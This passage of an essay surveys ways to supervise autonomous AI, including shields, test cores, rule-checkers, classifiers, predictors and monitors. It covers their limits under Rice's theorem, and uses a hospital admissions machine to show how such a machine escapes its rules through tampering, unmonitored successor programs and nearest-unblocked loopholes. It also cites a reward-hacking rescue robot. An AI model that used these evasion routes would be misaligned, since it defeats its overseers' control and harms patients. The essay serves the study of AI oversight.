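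A designer can put the shield before the agent, where it supplies a list of safe actions to choose from, or after the agent, where it replaces unsafe choices. In the second arrangement, the agent can rank several actions and the shield takes the first safe one. If none is safe, the shield substitutes its own action, which satisfies the rules but may be useless for anything else. For example, the shield on an admissions machine might cancel all surgery because doing so breaks no rule about discharges.

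Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the rules will hold as long as the environment behaves as the model allows. They also prove that the shield forbids an action only when it could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the model. If the pipe delivers 3 litres a second, which the model doesn't allow, neither proof applies. The proofs don't depend on how the agent learns, which helps when supervising a creative system. The agent can invent any strategy for running the tank, and the shield checks only what the strategy does to the water.

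However, the agent may never learn to avoid unsafe actions itself. In one version of the method, when the agent proposes an unsafe action, the shield carries out a safe one instead, and the agent is rewarded as if its own proposal had worked. The shield therefore has to stay in place after training. The admissions machine's external constraint has the same weakness.

Some shields allow a little risk. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a simulated agent crossing slippery ground near lava, with shields that set the permitted risk at 0.01 or 0.001. Both shields kept the agent out of the lava nearly all the time, but a few violations occurred during training. An agent without a shield kept falling in throughout, yet it earned a reasonable reward, so the reward alone would not have revealed the problem.

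### Testing a copy of the machine

The consequence engine and the shield both need a model of what each action does. In *The "big red button" is too late*, Arnold and Scheutz (2018) propose a safeguard, called an "ethical core", for machines whose inner workings are almost unknown to their designers. It would run underneath the supervised system, in a layer of software that the system cannot reach.

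At random intervals, the core copies the running system and connects the copy to a simulated world that matches the real one. It then gives the copy a moral problem with a known solution. The original keeps working, with no sign that a test is under way. If the copy solves the problem, the core deletes it. If the copy fails, the core brings the original to a safe stop and then shuts down both.

The core tests the machine on simulated decisions rather than live ones, so it samples what the machine tends to do and never vetoes a particular act. Arnold and Scheutz imagine a rescue robot that earns credit for each wounded person it reports, and learns to wound healthy people so that it has more to report. The core might detect this in simulation before the robot hurts anyone, but only if the scenarios expose the fault. If one scenario in 20 does, the core will need 20 tests on average. At one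 test a day, the robot would work for an average of nearly three weeks before the core detected the fault.

Arnold and Scheutz accept that passing the tests doesn't guarantee good behaviour, and they would prefer a transparent machine whose principles people could verify. They also claim, without proving it, that generating a moral problem along with its solution is computationally easier than solving one, however intelligent the machine is. This is plausible for problems that a program constructs backwards from the answer. But the dialysis unit had no agreed answer, and a hospital would particularly want to test the machine on cases like that.

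### Checks on language-model agents

In many autonomous systems, a language model now chooses actions such as running code or sending messages. Designers supervise these systems with rule-checkers, which test each action against written rules just before it runs, and classifiers, separate trained models that score text for signs of harm.

AgentSpec, a rule-checker that Wang, Poskitt and Sun described in 2025, follows the five steps fairly closely. Each rule names an event that triggers it, the conditions to check and what to do if they hold, such as stopping the agent or asking the user. The rules prevented unsafe actions in more than 90 per cent of the tests with agents that write and run code, and in all of the tests with simulated household robots. The results were worse when a language model wrote the rules. For the household robots, about 96 per cent of the actions these rules flagged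 were unsafe, but the rules caught only about 71 per cent of the unsafe actions.

The best-known classifiers are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations with its models for dangerous information, mainly about weapons. In the company's 2025 tests, they cut the success rate of attempts to extract such information from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. They also refused an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary requests and used about 24 per cent more computing power. In Anthropic's 2026 version, a first check that needs little computing power reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second check that needs more. This version refuses about 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic. These figures come from the developer and concern a narrow subject, in which harmful requests are easier to define than unsafe discharges.

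### A predictor without goals

A language model that supervises another language model may share its faults. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a supervisor with no goals of its own, which they call a Scientist AI. It would learn to explain data and estimate how likely statements are to be true, and would keep no memory between questions. They think adapted language models could do the job in the short term, though not perfectly reliably. The full system is still a research plan.

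The supervising program would estimate the probability that a proposed action violates at least one plausible interpretation of the safety rule. If that probability is above a threshold that people have chosen, the program would reject the action, and a simpler system with narrower abilities might take over.

Testing a decision against every plausible reading of a word like "safe" means that nobody has to pick one reading in advance, but it also makes the predictor stricter as people think of more readings. Suppose "safe discharge" has 20 plausible readings and a discharge has a 1 per cent chance of violating each one. If those chances are independent, the probability of violating at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent. Real readings overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but a hospital with a threshold of 10 per cent might still block discharges that nearly all its doctors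 considered safe.

A later mathematical treatment, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), has the predictor compare releasing an answer with withholding it. The guard withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by a set amount or more. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, which are the chance that harm happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Doubling the risk from 1 to 2 per cent raises the log-odds by about 0.7, as does doubling it from 0.01 to 0.02 per cent. Such a guard is therefore very strict about small risks, which makes more sense for a catastrophe than for a minor harm such as a bad night's sleep.

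The comparison also assumes that withholding is fairly safe. The paper says that cases where it isn't need separate analysis, and that a guard on actions needs a cautious default. In a hospital, few defaults are safe for everyone. Keeping the old woman in her bed protects her but delays the surgical patient, so the prediction step has to forecast the consequences of the veto as carefully as those of the discharge.

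### Counting the false alarms

Even a very accurate checker can produce mostly false alarms, because harmful decisions are rare. Suppose the admissions machine makes a million decisions, of which 100 are harmful. The checker catches 99 per cent of the harmful decisions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 99 | 1 | 100 |
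| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

The checker raises about 10,100 alarms, and fewer than one in a hundred is real. At five minutes each, a doctor would need about 840 hours to look into them all. A doctor who has dismissed a hundred false alarms in a row may well dismiss a real one too.

The hospital could skip the doctor and block every flagged decision automatically. It would block 9,999 harmless decisions to stop 99 harmful ones, or 101 harmless decisions for each harmful one. This is worth doing only if the average harm prevented is more than 101 times the harm done by a needless block, which is surely true for a fatal mistake but probably not for an uncomfortable transfer between wards.

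Lowering the false-alarm rate helps a great deal. At 0.05 per cent, the rate Anthropic reports for its newer classifier, the checker would raise about 500 false alarms, and one alarm in six would be real. A hospital should not assume that a program judging discharges would match that rate, but it should ask for both error rates, because "99 per cent accurate" could describe either checker.

The calculation also assumes that somebody can identify the 100 harmful decisions. Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, distinguished decisions with clear standards from those with fuzzy ones. A bet on a horse has a clear standard, since the horse wins or it doesn't, and a long record of bets shows how good the bettor is. For decisions with fuzzy standards, such as choosing a career, Moor thought people should judge a computer largely by the justifications it gives. His example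 was MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on treating bacterial infections and could explain its advice. In an early evaluation, experts found 75 per cent of its recommendations acceptable, and they sometimes disagreed with one another about the right treatment.

A hospital can measure a checker's errors on a fairly clear standard, such as "nobody at home", by telephoning patients' families. On a fuzzy standard, such as "unsafe discharge", it can measure only how often the checker's decision differs from that of whoever reviews the case, and it should also require the checker to give reasons.

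### Choosing what to test

One way to reduce the alarms is to test fewer decisions. Suppose the selection step sends the checker only a tenth of the million decisions, including 90 of the 100 harmful ones. The checker then raises about 1,000 false alarms instead of 10,000, but 11 harmful decisions go undetected instead of 1. Ten of those 11 never reached the checker, so making it more accurate would not help catch them.

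The hospital therefore needs a good way to tell which decisions matter. Moor considered and rejected three maxims about which decisions computers should never make. The first would reserve for people any decision they want to make themselves, but if a computer diagnosed illness much better than doctors do, using it could save many lives. The second would reserve for people any decision they make more competently than computers, but it may be right to accept a less competent computer if the work is dangerous or extremely dull. The third would bar computers from making any decision that people cannot override, but Moor imagined a world in which computers drive cars far more safely than people do, and accidents rise sharply whenever people take over. A hospital that refers every doubtful case to a doctor is assuming that the doctor will not make a worse decision than the computer would.

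The one exclusion he allowed was that computers should never decide what people's basic goals and values are, or which of them take priority. As a selection rule, this would send any such decision to a person. But decisions about priorities aren't always easy to recognize. Raising the weight for urgency in the dialysis unit from 1.1 to 1.3 might appear in a log as a routine adjustment, even though it changes which patient dies. The scheduling routine that emptied the old woman's bed had also put surgical patients ahead of frail ones, though no one had decided on that order.

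A list of important categories works better when the categories are easy to recognise. Arkin's governor could test every use of lethal force because the robot's controller had to request it. Winfield, Michael and colleagues point out that recognising when an action matters ethically is much harder for a robot that works among people. A push is more dangerous to a frail person than to a fit one, and less dangerous if a nurse is standing by.

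Selecting decisions by the size of the harm avoids the need for a list, but it is circular, because the selection step has to estimate the harm before the prediction step has run. It must therefore use an estimate that takes less computation and is less reliable. If that estimate comes from the admissions machine, the machine's mistakes determine which of its decisions get tested.

Even if every estimate is perfect, testing can miss harm that is spread across many small decisions. Suppose the hospital tests any decision that would do at least 100 points of harm. Moving a patient to another ward at night does 3 points, because she loses sleep and the new nurses don't know her. The scheduling routine makes fifty such moves, which do 150 points of harm in total, but the selection step doesn't send any of them for testing. Adding random checks wouldn't help, because a checker that looked at any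 one move would find 3 points of harm and approve it.

The obvious remedy is a running total. After 33 moves the total is 99, and the next move raises it to 102 and triggers a test. But the hospital has to decide what to add up and when to reset the total. If it keeps a total for each patient, fifty patients have 3 points each. If it keeps one for each ward and the moves are spread evenly over five wards, each ward has 30, which is still too few to trigger a test. If the total resets every Monday, the routine can make 33 moves a week indefinitely without a test. If it never resets, the hospital will eventually test everything.

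The same difficulty arises when the threshold is a probability. A system that takes 1,000 independent decisions, each with a 0.001 risk of a violation, has a 63 per cent chance of at least one violation. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* therefore distinguishes the threshold for each answer from the threshold for the remaining risk of the whole deployment. Arnold and Scheutz admit that their ethical core cannot deal with slow harms either. Their example is a way of distributing resources that seems fair on a small scale but eventually causes severe shortages.

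A threshold on harm would also have missed the machine's decision to write the scheduling routine. That decision did no harm at the time, but it led to all fifty moves. To catch such decisions, the hospital would have to test every program the machine writes, however harmless it looks.

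## Whether a checker can tell in advance what a program will do

The supervising program has to forecast far more when the admissions machine proposes to run its scheduling routine than when it proposes to send a patient home. Sending a patient home is one act that affects a few people, but the forecast for the routine has to cover everything it may ever do, for every patient and every state of the wards. A routine can move patients sensibly all year and then empty the wrong ward on the one night when two others are closed.

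Trying every case soon becomes impractical. If the routine bases its moves on 20 yes-or-no facts about the hospital, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations. With 60 facts there are about 10¹⁸, and a computer that tried a million a second would need more than 36,000 years. A checker can instead analyse the program's text, as programmers do when they look for mistakes. But no method of analysis can give the right answer for every program, and the proof is short.

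### A program that does the opposite of the forecast

Suppose a company offers the hospital a perfect checker. The checker takes the text of any program and an input for it. After a finite time, it always returns "harmful" if running the program on that input would harm a patient, and "safe" if it wouldn't.

1. The text of a program is data, so one program can take the text of another, or its own, as input. Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, do this routinely.
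2. A programmer writes a new program, Contrary, which contains a copy of the checker. Given the text of some program P, Contrary first runs the checker on P, with P's own text as the input.
3. If the checker returns "harmful", Contrary stops and does nothing else. If the checker returns "safe", Contrary discharges every patient in the hospital.
4. The programmer now gives Contrary its own text. The checker inside it has to return a verdict on exactly this run.
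5. If the verdict is "harmful", Contrary stops and nobody comes to harm, so the verdict is wrong. If the verdict is "safe", Contrary empties the wards, so the verdict is wrong again.
6. If the checker never returns a verdict, Contrary waits forever and harms nobody, but the company promised an answer.

Improving the checker doesn't help, because the programmer can build a new Contrary around the improved version. Keeping the checker's code secret would make it harder for the admissions machine to write Contrary on purpose, but there would still be a program that the checker gets wrong.

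Turing's original result, from 1936, concerned the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. The same construction works if Contrary runs forever when the verdict is "stops" and stops when the verdict is "runs forever". Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly in every case.

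In the halting problem, a checker can confirm that a program stops by running it until it does, but waiting never shows that a program will run forever, because one that is still running might stop later. Similarly, a checker that simulates a program for longer and longer on more and more inputs will eventually find any harmful order the program can issue, but if the program can't issue one, the search may never end.

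In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice generalised Turing's result. His theorem covers any property that depends only on which output, if any, a program gives for each input. If at least one program has the property and at least one lacks it, no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether that program has it.

The proof uses the halting problem. Suppose a program that never gives any output lacks the property (if it has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property). Choose a program G that has the property. For any program T and input I, write a new program that runs T on I, discards the result, and then behaves exactly like G. The new program has the property if T stops and lacks it if T runs forever. An algorithm that could always tell whether a program has the property would therefore solve the halting problem.

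Rice's theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text or running time, some of which are easy to check. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) gives as examples whether a program has fewer than a million internal states and whether it stops within 100 steps. A checker can count the states. It can also run the program for 100 steps on every possible beginning of an input, because the program can read at most 100 symbols in that time. Whether a program harms a patient falls under the theorem if the hospital treats the program's orders as its output and can tell from the orders alone whether they do harm.

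### The suspicious engineer and the superintelligence

In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) turned the result into a moral dilemma for a robot. An engineer with a criminal past delivers software for a railway switch, along with its full source code. The robot ought to keep her in custody if the software could ever send a train onto a track where people are working, and let her go otherwise. Exactly one choice is right, the robot has all the information, and nothing depends on chance. Yet no algorithm can make the right choice for every piece of software she might deliver.

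The engineer also promises that her software will always finish within *c* × *n* + *c* steps for an input of *n* symbols, where *c* is a fixed number. This rules out endless loops, but Englert and his co-authors prove that the halting problem still arises. For any program B and input *y*, the engineer could write switch software that reads an input of *n* symbols and simulates the first *n* steps of B on *y*. If B stops within those steps, the software sends the train towards the workers, and otherwise it does nothing. Every run is short, but some input sends the train towards the workers exactly when B eventually stops, because a long enough input gives the simulation enough steps. A robot that could always judge such software correctly could therefore solve the halting problem.

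Given unlimited time, a robot could detect every malicious program by trying inputs, but it would hold some innocent engineers forever. Englert and colleagues do not claim that a human guard would do better. They accept that the difficult cases may be rare and artificial, since the theorem is about the worst case, and note that even defining a "typical" program is hard. They favour a ban on autonomous weapons, and worry that governments might use the theorem to excuse a robot's crimes as provably unavoidable. That would be a poor excuse, because the theorem shows that every checker fails in some cases but gives no reason to think that it failed in the case under investigation.

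*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies a similar argument to machines far more intelligent than people. The paper assumes that people have defined harm perfectly in a programming language. It also assumes that the machine can simulate any program, that its input is as complex as the state of the world, and that it has at least one operation that harms people and takes a finite time. To contain the machine, a control program must stop it from running whenever it would do harm and let it run otherwise.

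Their proof builds a program that runs any chosen program T on an input I and then carries out the harmful operation. This program harms people exactly when T stops, so a perfect test for harm would solve the halting problem. They conclude that no single algorithm can contain such a machine in all circumstances, and that the error rate can at best be very small but above zero. Iyad Rahwan, a co-author, went further in the Max Planck Society's announcement, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, calling the containment algorithm unusable. The theorem doesn't support that, because an algorithm that is wrong about some programs may still be useful for others.

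*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), published by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues that engineers need to understand particular programs, not every possible one. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is predictable. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

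To block this reply, Alfonseca assumes that the machine can simulate any program. If a single machine will run any program it is given as input, predicting what it will do on every input is as hard as predicting what every program will do. The Centre answers that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, and that a machine can solve the problems people care about without doing so. It concedes that such an AI might still be too complicated to predict in practice.

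The reply is right about the theorem, but it doesn't settle the hospital's case, because the admissions machine writes new programs every winter. Studying one program thoroughly wouldn't be enough, so the hospital would have to control which programs the machine may run.

### Giving up some useful programs

Alfonseca's control program has to let every harmless program run. If the hospital drops that requirement, the supervising program can refuse everything it can't prove safe. It then never has to approve a harmful program, provided its proofs are sound and its definition of harm is right. It would refuse Contrary, for example. That refusal would be unnecessary if Contrary responds to it as it would to a verdict of "harmful", by doing nothing, but the hospital has no use for Contrary anyway.

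Other refusals cause more trouble. A checker meant to ensure that programs eventually stop could, as Hamlen and colleagues suggest, accept only those that stop within 100 steps, but it would then reject a useful program that needs 101. Suppose the admissions machine writes 1,000 routines in a year, of which 990 are harmless, and the checker can prove 700 of them safe. It refuses the other 300, including 290 harmless ones. A programmer who spent four hours reviewing each refusal would need 1,200 hours, or thirty 40-hour weeks. The hospital wanted to avoid waiting for programmers, so it would be tempted to make the checker less strict.

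The hospital could get fewer refusals by making the machine write in a restricted language. One common restriction allows a loop only if the program fixes the number of repetitions before the loop begins. Every program in such a language stops, but the railway switch example shows that this isn't enough, because the engineer's software always stopped too. The language also has to limit a program's inputs or the orders it can give. For example, it could restrict each routine to five ward moves a week. One routine would then have needed ten weeks to make the fifty moves that emptied the old woman's bed, but the machine could still have made them in a week by writing ten routines. The limit would have to apply to all the routines together.

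Alfonseca and colleagues reject restricted programs for a superintelligence because they think problems such as epidemics, poverty and climate change need machines without such limits. They may be right about some of those problems, but bed planning is much simpler. A hospital could probably do most of it with short loops and a few permitted orders, and ask a programmer to write the rest. A generous limit on repetitions rules out few useful programs but makes checking harder. A language that allows a billion repetitions can express almost anything the hospital needs, but the checker may take far too long to work through all the cases.

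A programmer can also do much of the checker's work. In proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in 1997, a program arrives with a proof that it obeys a stated policy. The computer checks the proof before running the program. Finding a proof can take great ingenuity, but checking one only requires confirming that each step follows from earlier steps by an accepted rule. Programmers originally had to write these proofs by hand, but a compiler can now produce them for some policies. Englert and his co-authors want the law to require makers of intelligent machines to supply a specification, the software and a proof that a computer can check.

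This arrangement suits software written by an AI, because the hospital doesn't have to trust the AI. The admissions machine could write both the routine and the proof, and a small proof checker would reject any mistake or trick in the proof. The hospital would still have to write the specification, because otherwise the machine could prove something true but irrelevant. For example, the scheduling routine could come with a valid proof that it never discharges a patient with nobody at home, since it only moves patients between wards. Each proof also covers only one version of a program, so a program that rewrites itself needs a new proof for every version.

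Some safe programs can never be proved safe. If every safe program had a proof, a checker could decide whether any program was safe by searching at the same time for a proof of safety and for an input that leads to harm. One search would always succeed, but Turing's result shows that no checker can decide this for every program. So a hospital that demands proofs will always refuse some safe programs, though perhaps few that it needs.

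Another reply to the theorem is that real machines are finite, whereas Turing's had an unlimited tape. A computer with *n* bits of memory can be in at most 2ⁿ different states. If it receives no new input and runs for more than 2ⁿ steps, it must have returned to an earlier state, so it will repeat itself forever. In principle, then, a larger computer can solve the halting problem for a smaller one by running its program for more than 2ⁿ steps and checking whether it has stopped. But this can take impractically long, since even 300 bits, which hold fewer than 40 letters of text, allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states. Alfonseca and his co-authors mention a machine with six states and two symbols, in effect a program of twelve instructions, that stops only after more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps.

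Finiteness helps more if the hospital also limits size and running time. Contrary has to contain the checker and run it to the end. If the hospital allows each routine one second of computing and the checker needs an hour, no permitted routine can be Contrary. The proof then gives no reason to think the checker is wrong about any permitted routine, but the hospital has to wait an hour to check a routine that runs for at most a second.

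### Watching the program as it runs

The supervising program could instead let the routine run and stop it just before a forbidden step. This avoids the halting problem. No algorithm can always tell whether a program will ever issue a forbidden order, but a monitor only has to recognise the order when the program issues it. The monitor could stop Contrary at the first discharge.

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a monitor of this kind can enforce. The rule must meet three conditions:

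- The monitor can judge each run by itself, without comparing it with other runs the program might have had.
- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can repair it. The monitor can't see the future, so it can't allow a bad step in the hope that the program will put things right.
- Any run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists use the term "safety properties" for rules like these, which require that some bad thing never happens. Schneider's example is a rule that a program may not send messages after reading a file. The monitor needs to store only whether the program has read a file. If it has, the monitor stops it when it next tries to send a message. The monitor must also detect every way of sending a message, including obscure ones. In the hospital, a routine might discharge a patient without using the discharge order, for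 instance by booking her transport home and marking her bed as free.

By contrast, a monitor can't enforce a rule that something good must eventually happen. Suppose a customer has paid a shop. A monitor can stop the shop from doing anything except deliver the goods, but the shop can still do nothing. However long the customer has waited, the goods might still arrive tomorrow, so there is never a moment at which the monitor can detect a violation.

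Asimov's First Law contains both kinds of rule. A monitor can enforce the ban on injuring people if it can recognise the steps that would injure them. The clause about allowing harm through inaction requires the machine to do something. Suppose the hospital wants every urgent referral to reach a doctor eventually. If the machine leaves a referral unread for a week, it hasn't yet broken the rule, because it may still pass the referral on the next day. A monitor that can only stop the machine therefore has no violation to detect, and stopping the machine wouldn't get the referral to a doctor.

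A deadline removes only part of the difficulty. If a referral must reach a doctor within four hours, the machine breaks the rule at a definite moment. But Schneider points out that a monitor can't stop the clock by stopping a program. Shutting down the admissions machine after three hours and 59 minutes won't get the referral read. If the rule counts the program's steps instead of hours, the monitor can prevent a violation by stopping the program before it reaches the limit, but the patient still goes without a doctor. To protect her, the supervising program must be able to do something else, such as page a doctor after three hours, and the guarantee then depends on whether a doctor answers.

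### Changing the program before it runs

Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider later studied supervising programs that rewrite other programs before running them. The rewritten program must always obey the rule, and if the original already obeyed it, the two must behave equivalently. A rewriter can build a monitor into the program, but it can also do things that no monitor can.

Their example is a rule that a program must behave exactly as it would if a secret file did not exist. A monitor can't enforce this rule because it observes only what the program does, not what it would have done without the file. A rewriter can enforce it by changing the program so that any list of files it requests omits the secret one. A program that would have ignored the file behaves as before, and any other program can no longer react to it. The rewriter doesn't need to determine which kind of program it was given.

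A hospital could use the same method to stop bed allocation from depending on whether patients have private insurance. The rewriter would change each routine so that every request for a patient's insurance status returned a blank. Nobody would have to prove that the original routine favoured insured patients. The new routine could still favour people from rich districts, who are more likely to have insurance, because the rule covers only the insurance record.

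Some rules are also beyond any rewriter. If "equivalent" programs are those that stop on the same inputs, for example, no rewriter can enforce the rule that a program must stop on at least one input. The hospital must also trust the rewriter. In his doctoral dissertation, Hamlen addressed this by building a rewriter for Microsoft's .NET software platform with an extra certification step that formally proves the rewritten code obeys the policy.

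### Trying a design in a learned model

People may dislike what a program does even if it has been proved to obey its rules. To find out in advance, Hibbard (2012), in *Decision Support for Safe AI Design*, proposed running an AI in a model of the world before anyone runs it in the real world. Winfield's robot simulated the next ten seconds of its own moves, but Hibbard wanted to explore the long-term consequences of a whole design, especially of its goals.

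A learning program first observes people, objects and the actions of many other AI systems, and its only action is to report a model. It chooses the model *q* that maximises P(*h* | *q*) × 4^(−|*q*|), where *h* is everything it has observed and |*q*| is the length of the model in bits. The first factor is higher for models that make the observations more probable, and the second is lower for longer models. A model ten bits longer than another has to make the observations about a million times more probable (4¹⁰) to be chosen over it. Hibbard allows only models with finite memory, for which the halting problem is decidable, and proves that the learning program can find the best one in finite time.

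The designers then run the proposed AI in this model many times, up to a fixed end date, and study the simulated futures using maps and statistics such as people's health and wealth. These futures show what the AI would bring about if its model of the world were right. Hibbard doesn't claim that they are accurate, but they can reveal a bad goal even when the forecast is poor. If the admissions machine's goal were to free as many beds as possible, the designers might see a simulated hospital with empty wards and sick people at home.

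Hibbard also considered that the AI might work out that people will watch the simulation's results, and offer to act for them in the real world if they change the simulation in its favour. He therefore gives the AI no goals beyond the simulation's end date and lets nobody look at the results until the simulation is over, but he doesn't claim that this fully solves the problem. He thought the greatest risk was that users would be tempted to modify the system to act in the real world on their behalf. The proposal also needs safe AI systems of human-level ability to supply the actions that the learning program observes. Hibbard left the search for a computationally feasible version to future work.

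A hospital could test a scheduling routine with a much simpler simulator. Running the routine through several winters might well have revealed that the fifty small moves emptied the old woman's bed. Rare faults are harder to find. If a routine goes wrong on one day in 10,000, the hospital has a 37 per cent chance of missing the fault in 10,000 independent simulated days, and a 5 per cent chance of missing it in 30,000 days, or more than 80 years. Simulating random days also won't reveal a fault that depends on a particular date if that date falls after the simulation ends. Englert and his co-authors mention the Michelangelo virus, whose effects appeared only on a specific day of the year.

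## How a machine that writes programs could escape the rules

A program that the checker misjudges does no harm until it runs, and even then it can do harm only if it can affect patients. So the objection that a machine could override its rules needs more than the limits of checking. It has four premises, all of which have to be true of the same program:

1. The machine can write programs and get them to run.
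2. The supervising program does not test that act, or cannot judge it.
3. The new program has enough access to matter, for example to the bed register or to the rules themselves.
4. The machine has some tendency to produce such a program, because of its goals or by accident.

The hospital can defeat the objection by making any one of these false. It could let the machine write routines and have a programmer install them, but a programmer who installs a thousand a year without reading them provides no check. The ability to write programs is also hard to remove completely. A machine with no programming tools might still issue standing instructions, such as "move anyone who has been on this ward for ten days", and a clerk who follows them is in effect running a program the machine wrote.

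The selection step determines whether the supervising program tests a new routine. It may skip the routine because writing one harms nobody at the time. Testing every routine closes that gap, but no checker can judge every program correctly. The hospital could still refuse any routine it can't prove safe, but it would lose many useful ones.

A program's access consists of what it can read and change. A routine that can read the list of empty beds but can't change it cannot move a patient by itself. But routines can combine their access. If one may mark patients as fit to move and another may move any patient marked that way, together they can move a patient whom neither could move alone.

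Whether the machine tends to produce harmful programs depends on its goals and faults. The hospital can examine the other three premises without knowing either.

### Tampering, successors and unlisted options

Critics often picture tampering, in which the machine changes its own rules or the program that checks them. For example, it might delete the rule about patients who have nobody at home, and the supervising program would then stop checking discharges against that rule.

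A machine can also leave the rules and the checker unchanged and create a successor program to which the rules don't apply. The scheduling routine was a mild example, because its moves still reached the selection step, which treated each one as minor. In a clearer example, the routine would run on the porters' computer, which the supervising program doesn't monitor.

Finally, the machine can find an option that the rules don't cover. Suppose the hospital rents rooms in a nearby hotel for people with early appointments. The machine proposes to put the eighty-year-old woman in one of them, alone. The supervising program tests the proposal and allows it, because the rule only forbids sending such a patient home.

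A company that dislikes a law has similar choices. It can bribe an official to change the law, move its business to a subsidiary abroad or look for a loophole, but only the bribe changes the law itself. Likewise, an auditor who compared the hospital's rules and checking software before and after an escape would find a difference only if the machine had tampered with them.

A machine could also propose the hotel room without modifying itself or writing a new program. It could do so even if its code were permanently burned into a chip, so locking the code or forbidding the machine to write software would not help the woman in the hotel.

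### The nearest option that no rule forbids

The obvious response, adding a rule about hotels, may not help much. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, explains why. Suppose a system ranks option X highest, and its designers add a penalty that they think covers X and everything like it. The system may then choose the option most similar to X that doesn't trigger the penalty.

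Suppose the admissions machine scores ways of freeing the woman's bed. Sending her home alone scores 100, the hotel scores 97, and sending her home with daily visits from a nurse scores 80 because the machine has to find a nurse. The hospital wants the nurse visits, but when it forbids sending her home alone, the machine picks the hotel. To get the nurse visits by adding prohibitions, the hospital has to forbid every option that scores more than 80, and it doesn't know how many there are. If there are fifteen, the hospital needs fifteen rules, and it may learn that it needs each one only when the machine proposes the next bad option.

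The highest-scoring options tend to be similar because they share whatever produces the high score. Sending her to the hotel frees the bed as quickly as sending her to the empty house, and it is bad for her for much the same reason. The hospital should therefore be suspicious if a new rule barely lowers the machine's score, though the machine may have found a good alternative.

*Nearest unblocked strategy* limits the argument to systems that meet three conditions. The system searches for options that satisfy some criterion, so blocking one leads it to others. The domain is too complicated for anyone to describe all the neighbouring options. And the system has no complete test of what people value. In noughts and crosses, a designer who forbids the centre square can check the other eight and confirm that none is equivalent to it. Chess has far too many positions to check this way, but a chess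 program can recognise checkmate exactly, so its designers don't have to keep patching the definition of a win. In the hospital example, there are too many options to check and no complete test of what people value.

People who want to obey only the letter of a law behave similarly. After lawmakers ban a profitable scheme, people often switch to one that barely complies. This is evidence about people rather than programs, but people looking for loopholes meet the same conditions. An early program called EURISKO also found a nearby strategy after the rules of a war game changed.

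A human colleague would understand from the first rule that the hotel was wrong too. This inference seems simple because a single word can stand for something very complicated. The word "poisonous", for example, covers a set of molecules that has no simple boundary. If the machine already knew everything that people mean by "unsafe", the hospital would only need to tell it to avoid unsafe discharges.

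*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* raises the possibility that a machine could learn the general idea from the patches themselves. With enough examples, it might infer restrictions very different from the ones it has seen, such as a ban on imprisoning small children. It might also learn only to manipulate the people who write the patches. A comment on the paper objects that people who patch present-day chatbots know their systems well enough to write fairly general patches. The hospital's second rule could likewise cover any place where the woman would be alone at night, which would exclude hotels, guest houses and a relative's empty flat together. But general patches work best against the kinds of options somebody has already thought of, and people use creative systems partly to find new ones.

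Arbital's remedy is to list what the system may do instead of what it may not. Computer security specialists follow a similar principle called fail-safe defaults, under which a program has no access unless somebody has granted it. With a permitted list, the machine would have to ask before using the hotel. The hospital would lose some of what Gregory called "appropriate novelty", because the list also delays good ideas. The hospital would also have to watch for combinations of permitted actions. The scheduling routine only moved patients between wards, which could be on the permitted list.

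### Wiener and Samuel in 1960

People were already arguing about whether a machine could escape its makers' control when computers could barely play board games. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), lectured on the subject in Chicago in December 1959, and *Science* published a version the following May. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the common belief that only what people have put into a machine can come out of it. Those who believed this often concluded that people could always step in and change what a machine was doing.

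His main example was a program that played checkers. It scored every legal move on factors such as pieces gained and freedom to move, and chose the move with the highest total. From time to time it stopped playing, searched its record of past games for the weights on these factors that best matched the games it had won, and resumed playing with the new weights. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it. It remained clumsy in the endgame because it used the same strategy throughout.

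The programmer had fixed the list of factors, but the machine had found the weights. Wiener thought this was enough to show originality, and that the makers of such machines no longer fully controlled them. The program made only legal moves, but it won with ones its opponent hadn't foreseen, so obeying the rules of the game did not ensure that its programmer could understand its play.

Wiener expected further levels. A machine could choose moves, learn how to weigh them, and then learn how much of the past to learn from. The admissions machine might assign beds, revise its weights for assigning them, and decide how many winters of records to use. With each added level, the people in charge would know less about how it reached its conclusions.

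He thought people might always come to understand such machines eventually, but possibly not until the machine had finished its task. A driver who reacts too slowly will hit the wall even if the brakes work. Suppose the admissions machine writes a routine every minute and a programmer needs four hours to review one. In an eight-hour day the machine writes 480 routines and the programmer reviews two, so the hospital can read any routine it chooses but not all of them in time.

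Being able to stop the machine isn't enough either, because operators need to know what it is doing to know when to switch it off. Wiener compared operators without that knowledge to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand because their bodies don't tell them what position they are in. In his industrial example, a program maximises production at a bottle factory, and the owner could go bankrupt before learning that he should have stopped the machine six months earlier.

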